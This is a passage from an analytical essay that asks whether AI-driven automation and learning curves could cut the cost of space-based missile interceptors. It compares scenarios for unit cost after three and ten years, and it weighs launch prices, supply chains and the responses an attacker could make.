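Before the economy could grow this fast, machinery would have to rise from 1.1% of American output today to about 17%. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models this transition, using electricity output to measure the economy's size. If industry used its equipment as much as it does today, electricity output would double in about four years, quadruple in six and grow eightfold in nearly eight. Running everything around the clock would cut the time for eightfold growth to about five years, not counting construction delays.

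Binder expects physical goods to become more expensive at first, because investors would outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers. A government that wanted thousands of interceptors would have to compete with those investors. Even if he is right about the explosion, interceptors might become more expensive for several years before getting cheaper.

He says an automated economy could outproduce any rival in every kind of weapon, and that a two-year head start would give it four times the rival's production. It would need no defence workers and ever fewer soldiers. But interceptors do not make more machines, so a country that built them early would grow more slowly and have far fewer weapons later than if it had waited.

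The timing depends on when AGI arrives. Binder wrote in August 2026 that current systems were not close to it, and that nobody knew whether it would arrive in 2030 or 2050. He does not think a few tasks that only people could do would prevent rapid growth. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) is an interview with Binder about the series for Forethought's podcast. A reader who shared the interview thought Binder had shown that such rapid growth was possible but had said very little about how likely it was.

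### How fast robot production is growing

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimated robot production for the research group Epoch AI:

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly production |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
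| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

Humanoid production is growing fastest, but from a tiny base, and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Production of robotic arms, which already do much of the work in car and electronics factories, is growing slowly.

Denain and Rivière then asked what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual jobs, and looked at how quickly industries had responded to wars. American fighter production, for example, grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War mobilisation and 2.8-fold a year afterwards. In the most comparable cases, this yearly multiple rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2.

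A robot factory might take six to nine months to build in China with unlimited funding, and two years or more in most Western countries, though converting a car plant could take as little as six months. Most parts, such as cameras and batteries, are already plentiful. The main shortage would be of precision reducers, gearboxes that turn a motor's fast spin into a slower, stronger movement. A basic humanoid needs six of one type, and the world makes about 3 million of that type a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if nobody else buys any. That is about 30 times the number of humanoids made in 2025.

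Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, factories could clearly be making 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5–10 million a year plausible, and say more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. They assume people still run the factories, and mostly set aside robots that build robots, because such robots would matter only after many capable robots were already at work.

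Even the lowest of these figures would be ample for building interceptors. A plant that made 1,600 a year would probably need thousands of workers at most, so a shortage of robots is unlikely to hold it back. It is less clear when robots will be able to do such precise work.

### Routes from AI to a cheaper interceptor

AI could reduce the price of an interceptor in at least six ways, and they are at very different stages:

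| Route | How it would save money | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Design and simulation | Engineers compare more designs and find simpler ones | Early use |
| Software | AI writes and checks guidance and ground-control code | AI coding is in wide use |
| Factory labour | AI directs workers, or robots replace them | Robots do repetitive jobs and a few flexible ones |
| Inspection and testing | AI analyses test results and prepares safety and quality documents | AI can help with paperwork, but physical tests remain |
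| Suppliers | Makers of sensors and other parts save in the same ways | Depends on each supplier |
| Capital goods | Robots build cheaper machine tools and factories | Robotic arms help make robots, but people still run the process |

Automation is most advanced in software. Binder reports that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. Military satellite makers could use help with software, as Raytheon's trouble with SDA's tracking satellites suggests.

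Automated design is less advanced. GE Aerospace has used its own generative AI to produce a preliminary design for a hypersonic engine, according to ForkLog's *Generative AI Employed in Hypersonic Engine Design* (2026), but that is still a long way from a tested engine. Pimpale concedes that AI could speed up research only until engineers had to wait for physical experiments.

Robots can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, according to Binder, but building an interceptor requires much greater precision. In Hudson Institute's *Vanguard Manufacturing*, a munitions maker says bringing software and robotics to artillery shell production could make the factory much faster. He also says "we don't get to cheat the physics" of forging and heat treatment.

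Aerospace and defence companies have been slow to turn AI trials into routine use. BCG's *The AI-First Aerospace and Defense Company* (2026) finds that many projects remain "stuck in pilot mode", though a smaller group of companies already uses AI on a large scale. One difficulty, according to ATI's *AI for aerospace* (2026), is that engineers and factories need shared definitions before they can combine data from different tools and teams. Agreeing on these may be particularly hard for an interceptor programme that relies on many small suppliers.

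Automating programming, the most advanced route, may not save the most money. Software is largely a one-off cost, so on an order of 30,000 interceptors, even free programming might save little on each. A simpler design would lower the cost of every interceptor.

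## Does the learning-curve evidence support a fast, AI-driven fall in cost?

AI could affect the learning curve for an orbiting interceptor in three ways. It could speed up production, so that a factory moves along the existing curve faster. It could steepen the curve, so that each doubling of production saves more. Or it could lower the whole curve once, by doing work that people now do or by finding a simpler design. To compare their very different effects on cost, the examples below all start from a first-unit cost of $89 million, which fits CBO's $22 million average on a 90% curve. They exclude launch costs unless stated.

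### Faster production

CBO's constellation needs about 1,600 replacement interceptors a year. If AI and robots let a factory make 16,000 a year, it would have built ten times as many by any given date. On a 90% learning curve, each new interceptor would cost 30% less than one from the slower factory on the same date. But the buyer would be buying ten times as many, so its yearly bill would be about seven times as large.

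If the buyer still wants only 30,000 interceptors, making them faster does not change their average cost. The fast factory would finish the first 7,800 in six months, then have little to do until those wore out about five years later. If it lost production experience as quickly as Lockheed's airliner plant did, it would need about 40% more labour per interceptor when it restarted.

### A steeper curve

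A steeper curve would save much more. With an 80% progress ratio from the first item, the average cost of 30,000 interceptors would fall from $22 million to less than $5 million. But the curve would have to steepen early, because output doubles about ten times by the 1,000th item and fewer than five times between the 1,000th and the 30,000th. If AI steepened the curve only after the 1,000th interceptor, the 30,000th would cost about $10 million instead of $3 million.

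Estimators usually expect automation to flatten the learning curve, so it is unclear why AI would steepen it. An AI that learned ten times as much as people from every unit would lower the curve without changing its slope, because its advantage would be constant. AI would turn a 90% curve into an 80% one only if its advantage kept growing. It would need to learn about 2,000 times as much per unit as people do by the 1,000th interceptor, and about 100,000 times as much by the 30,000th.

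A more plausible claim is that AI would keep finding savings after people had run out of ideas. Many programmes' costs level off late in production, and AI might keep them falling at the earlier rate. That would help, but CBO's average already fits a curve that never levels off.

Davidson and Hadshar's forecast of an industrial explosion assumes a steep learning curve. They expect the cost of a robot to halve after the number of robots doubles one to five times, a progress ratio of 50–87%. They base this range partly on computer hardware, energy and chemicals. American munitions in the Second World War had a progress ratio of about 93%, so their cost would have taken nearly ten doublings to halve.

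### A one-time fall

Suppose AI does learn ten times as much from each unit. Once production is under way, the saving depends on the slope of the existing curve:

| Progress ratio | Unit cost, compared with human learning | How many times more AI must learn per unit for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | 79% | 3.6 billion |
| 90% | 70% | 3.8 million |
| 85% | 58% | 18,000 |
| 80% | 48% | 1,300 |

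Cutting the cost of CBO's 30,000 satellites by 30% would save about $200 billion, but better learning alone is very unlikely to make interceptors ten times cheaper.

A new design could lower the curve further, because it reduces the cost of the first item as well as later ones. The best precedent is Falcon 9, whose largest price fall came with its first version. Human engineers achieved that, so AI engineers might well do it again, perhaps for several components at once, but learning curves can't be used to predict whether they will.

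### How much of the cost could AI remove?

AI could also lower the curve by replacing paid work. If it makes a share *s* of the cost free, the remaining cost is

remaining cost = 1 − s

A tenfold fall therefore requires AI to remove 90% of the cost. If AI cuts a share s of the cost to 1/k of its old level, rather than to zero, the fraction of the total that remains is 1 − s + s/k. For example, making half of the cost ten times cheaper leaves 55% of the total.

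The most relevant breakdown comes from Brilliant Pebbles. FPRI cites GAO's 1991 figures for the pebbles in the first phase of SDI:

| Item | Cost, in 1991 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptors | $1.6 billion | 25% |
| Life jackets | $0.9 billion | 14% |
| Facilities integration, project management, contract fees and similar costs | $3.9 billion | 61% |

If AI had made everything in the last row free, the pebbles would still have cost 39% as much, a reduction by a factor of about 2.6. A tenfold reduction would also have required the hardware to become 74% cheaper. The 39% is within the 31–51% of spending that Pimpale found went to production and launch at two rocket companies. Both calculations are generous about what AI could save, since some of the work on facilities is physical. But the hardware rows include engineers' and factory workers' pay, which AI might also reduce, and the breakdown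 does not show how much of the hardware cost is pay.

Much of the hardware cost goes to suppliers, so the answer depends on whether they automate too. Suppose every company in the supply chain does 40% of the work on its product, by cost, and buys the other 60%. Suppose also that AI removes three-quarters of the cost of each company's own work. These shares are assumptions, but they show how the savings build up:

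| Who automates | Cost of the finished interceptor |
|---|---|
| The final manufacturer only | 70% |
| Its direct suppliers as well | 52% |
| Their suppliers as well | 41% |
| The whole supply chain | 25% |

Automating the suppliers raises the saving from 30% to 75%. That is only a fourfold fall in cost, because a quarter of the cost remains at every company. For a tenfold fall, AI would have to remove 90% of the cost everywhere, including at mines, power stations and machine-tool makers. Suppliers would also have to pass on their savings, which a company with no competitors has little reason to do.

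Launch prices also limit how far the cost can fall. At the Space Force's July price, putting a 715-kilogram satellite into orbit costs about $3.6 million, or 14% of the combined cost of launch and a $22 million satellite. Even if the satellite were free, the deployed interceptor would not be ten times cheaper unless launch prices fell too.

### From faster work to finished products

Software is a useful test of how far AI's gains reach, because programmers adopted AI early and keep detailed records of their work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier.

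AI had a large effect on the early stages of the work and a small one on the last:

| Measure of output | Change with AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Software releases | 1.3 times |

A developer who releases 30% more software for the same pay costs about 23% less per release, before paying for the AI. That saving is far smaller than the 17-fold increase in code might suggest. The researchers also found more new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months.

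They explain the pattern with a model in which AI's output and human effort are poor substitutes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that a shortage of one is hard to make up with more of the other. If AI's work and people's work start at 1 and have equal weight (an assumption that keeps the example simple), the model for one stage is

output = [½ × (AI's work)^(−3) + ½ × (people's work)^(−3)]^(−1/3)

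Doubling AI's work raises output by 21%. Multiplying it by ten raises output by 26%, and even an unlimited amount adds almost nothing more. Output can keep growing only if the human part of the job speeds up too.

An interceptor factory has many such stages. AI could draft a thousand designs in a day, but people would still have to choose one, build it, test it and accept delivery. The gap may narrow, though. Releases rose by only 10% with early tools that completed a programmer's lines, and by about 30% once developers added AI agents that wrote code alongside them. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, reports that Demirer attributes the disappointing results to ways of working that predate AI, and thinks companies could move people to the stages where work piles up. The researchers warn that their figures may not apply outside software. In manufacturing the gains could be smaller,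 because the later stages involve physical work.

### What factories have gained so far

The best factory data show that AI can raise costs before it lowers them. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) used Census Bureau data on American manufacturers for 2017 and 2021, and found that productivity fell at first in factories that adopted AI. These factories also accumulated more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut jobs, which suggests that the losses came from reorganising production. Early adopters that got through this period later grew faster on average.

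These data predate today's AI, and few factories had much experience with AI of any kind. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) finds that only 22.8% of plants reported using AI in 2021. But *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026), which uses more recent data, finds the same dip and recovery in profits at firms that had built AI deeply into their operations, with little effect on productivity or investment. A factory that adopts AI in the year it starts making interceptors might therefore spend much of a three-year forecast period in the dip.

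Aerospace companies mostly report savings on particular tasks:

- Anduril cut the time its engineers need to write step-by-step instructions for factory technicians from 12 hours to 90 minutes, according to BriefGlance's *Anduril Taps AI to Overhaul Factories, Slashing Production Times* (2026).
- An unnamed shipbuilder reduced its engineering effort by 40% and its lead times by 75%, BCG reports.
- Lockheed Martin plans to use automated machining and inspection from Hadrian, a start-up, according to American Machinist's *Lockheed Plans Factory-of-the-Future*.

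The first two are impressive, but neither measures the cost of a finished product. If writing instructions made up 2% of an interceptor's cost, Anduril's improvement would save less than 2%. On a long production run, the share saved would be even smaller, because engineers write most of the instructions once. The Lockheed plan could matter more, since it would automate work that a factory repeats for every unit, but it has not yet produced a cost figure.

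SpaceNews' *In aerospace, AI isn't replacing workers. It's filling a shortage* (2026) reports that Pentagon demand is growing faster than the workforce, so Voyager and other companies use AI to help experienced engineers work faster and manage more programmes rather than to employ fewer people. This would help deliver more hardware sooner, but it would lower the price only if the companies saved more than they spent on AI and passed some of the savings on to buyers.

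### Why AI's own price is a poor guide

The price of AI has fallen much faster than the price of any weapon. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In less than 18 months from January 2025, for example, the cost of answering a PhD-level science question fell from 30 cents to 0.04 cents. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a slower rate of five to ten times a year.

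Roodman and Bye also report that AI's price fell 18 times as fast as that of lithium batteries, which implies that batteries became about 13% cheaper each year. At those rates, AI's price falls tenfold in about 11 months, and the price of batteries does so in about 16 years. Mass production has succeeded with batteries, which are much simpler than interceptors.

The difference is partly because a better AI model can replace an older one on the same computers, and the developer can copy it almost for free. Every additional interceptor needs its own motor, sensor and fuel, as well as assembly and testing. AI's price also falls most slowly on tasks it has been able to do for some time. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of reaching a given score falls 75-fold a year at first, slowing to 4.7-fold a year after two years.

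Even if the price of AI kept falling 13-fold a year, the falls would soon have little effect on the cost of an interceptor. If AI takes over engineering work that makes up 30% of the cost, at a tenth of the human price, the interceptor's cost falls to 73% of the original. A year later AI is 13 times cheaper, and the cost falls to 70.2% of the original. After that, cheaper AI saves almost nothing, because nearly all the remaining cost is for other things. Further savings would have to come from AI doing new kinds of work, such as assembly.

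### Delays that learning does not remove

Manufacturers cannot learn from production until they have a product and a factory to make it in. According to Denain and Rivière, Tesla's Shanghai factory took eight months from breaking ground to trial production of cars, and Ford converted a Kentucky plant to electric vehicles in eight to ten months. Both were unusually fast. Much of the effort of setting up a factory goes into installing precision equipment, checking that it works and developing the manufacturing process. During the Second World War, the United States took four years to build a synthetic-rubber industry from almost nothing, despite enormous government funding.

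Flight tests take time as well. In the current interceptor competition, no interception is scheduled until June 2029, and production could start in 2030. AI can simulate far more engagements than the military could ever fly, but SDIO also relied on simulations, which could not show whether the real hardware would work. Ageing is particularly hard to test. An interceptor has to work at a moment's notice after five years in orbit, and the only direct test of that takes five years. Engineers can age parts faster with extra heat, vibration and radiation, but this might miss some faults.

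Faster production makes faults that are discovered late more expensive to fix. SDA's first Tranche 1 satellites will have been in orbit for about 16 months before they provide a service. In that time, a factory making 1,600 interceptors a year would complete about 2,100, and one making 16,000 a year would complete about 21,000. If the interceptors then turned out to have a serious fault, the faster factory would have ten times as many to repair or replace.

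The Pentagon also has to approve the design, and Congress has to fund it, usually one year at a time. Suppose a project takes seven years from first design to full production, and engineering accounts for three of them. If AI did the engineering ten times faster, the project would still take 4.3 years. AI could shorten some of the other four years by preparing test reports and safety documents, but officials may want more evidence before they trust an AI-designed weapon.

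### Could AI make the record irrelevant?

Every learning curve in this history comes from factories that people designed, staffed and ran. Such factories lose experience when workers leave and do not automatically share what they learn with competitors. AI could keep a perfect record of every unit and copy it to every plant. More importantly, the supply of workers has always limited production, and machines that can build more machines would remove that limit. No historical series includes an economy like that, so an average of past weapons may be of very little use in predicting its costs.

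Binder makes the strongest version of this case, because his calculation does not depend on a learning curve or on new technology. He uses input–output tables, which have had some success in forecasting. In 1945 their inventor, Wassily Leontief, used them to project US steel needs in 1950 and was within a couple of percentage points. Binder expects that when machines produce everything, including more machines, goods will become "exponentially cheap". He also criticises economists who predict small effects from AI by assuming that it will barely improve. This is a good criticism, because forecasters who assumed that AI would not improve have repeatedly been wrong.

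However, the usual estimate already includes some of AI's advantages. The standard learning curve assumes that a factory loses no know-how and that all production adds to one pool of experience. AI with a perfect memory would make those assumptions more accurate, but it would not make the curve steeper.

Rapid growth would not make learning especially fast either. If a factory doubles its output every year, its cumulative output also roughly doubles every year. On a 90% curve, its unit cost falls by only about 10% a year, so a tenfold fall takes about 22 years, compared with about ten on an 80% curve. An industrial explosion would therefore have to make interceptors cheap mainly by removing human labour from the whole supply chain rather than through experience.

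That could eventually happen, and the cost-share limit would then matter much less. But Leontief was forecasting an economy that worked much like the one he had measured, while Binder is forecasting one that does not yet exist. Binder also gives no date for AGI and expects prices to rise at first. His argument is a good reason to be uncertain about prices ten or more years from now, but it gives little support to a forecast of very cheap interceptors within three years.

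A much larger economy could also make interceptors affordable even if they got no cheaper. CBO's interceptor layer would cost an average of $37 billion a year. If the economy grew eightfold, that would be as easy to afford as about $5 billion is today. But rivals with growing economies could also afford more missiles.

### Would the attacker's weapons get cheaper too?

If AI makes interceptors and missiles cheaper by the same factor, the cost-exchange ratio does not change. Under CBO's assumptions, and with missiles priced like the Air Force's Sentinel, the defender would spend about $350 to offset each extra dollar the attacker spends. A few cases show how far AI could move that ratio:

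| Fall in the defender's costs | Fall in the attacker's costs | Defender's spending per attacker's dollar |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | $350 |
| Tenfold | Tenfold | $350 |
| Tenfold | Fourfold | $140 |
| Tenfold | None | $35 |

The defender might gain more from automation than the attacker. Orbiting interceptors need no silos, and Pimpale expects silos to stay expensive. A country with a long lead in AI could also cut its own costs before its rival did. But even a tenfold fall in the defender's costs alone would leave the ratio far above 1, the limit Paul Nitze set for SDI. To bring the ratio below 1, each interceptor would have to cost less than about $70,000, including launch. At $100 a kilogram, a price Starship has yet to reach, launch alone would cost $71,500 for a 715-kilogram satellite.

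Anti-satellite weapons would probably become cheaper too. A missile that destroys a satellite by hitting it needs a sensor and steering rockets similar to an interceptor's, but it needs no life jacket and does not have to survive for years in orbit. AI that made kill vehicles cheap would help both sides. The 40-to-1 cost advantage that Livermore estimated for such weapons over undefended pebbles would not change if both became ten times cheaper. Lasers may not need to become cheaper. FPRI reports that by 2019 Russia had given at least five of its mobile-missile divisions a laser that can dazzle satellites.

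The attacker can also cheaply make each interceptor less useful. Soviet scientists suggested in 1986 that their country could overwhelm a defence with unarmed, crudely guided missiles, which automated factories would be well suited to producing. In 2017 Russia tested a missile whose warheads each had a small rocket, so that one interceptor could not destroy them all after they separated. If a faster-burning missile forced the defender to deploy five times as many interceptors, it would cancel a fivefold fall in the price of each interceptor.

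### Unit cost after three and ten years

The scenarios below apply these effects to the same interceptor. They show the cost of the latest unit, in 2026 dollars, three and ten years after production begins, which on the current plan would be 2033 and 2040 at the earliest. Unless stated otherwise, production is 1,600 units a year on a 90% learning curve. The costs exclude launch, which would add about $3.6 million per satellite at the July price.

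Some scenarios have better evidence than others. The conventional one follows from CBO's estimate and an ordinary learning curve. The 80% curve matches wartime data, but those data cover labour hours rather than full costs. The cheap-design scenario assumes that CBO's figure is six to thirteen times the true cost, as NASA's first estimates were for Falcon 9's development. The full-automation scenario assumes that AGI arrives just as production starts. Its temporary 25% price rise and eventual 90% saving are illustrative, since Binder does not forecast the price of weapons.

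| Scenario | Assumption | After three years | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional factory | No effect from AI | $25 million | $20 million |
| Faster production | 16,000 interceptors a year | $17 million | $14 million |
| Faster learning | AI learns ten times as much from each unit | $17 million | $14 million |
| Automated management | AI removes 61% of the cost, the non-hardware share for Brilliant Pebbles | $10 million | $8 million |
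| Automated management and faster learning | Both of these savings, with no overlap | $7 million | $6 million |
| Steeper curve | 80% progress ratio from the first unit | $6 million | $4 million |
| Cheap new design | First unit costs $7–15 million instead of $89 million | $1.9–4.1 million | $1.6–3.4 million |
| Full automation | Costs rise by 25% at first; AI and robots remove 90% of them by year ten | $31 million | $2 million |
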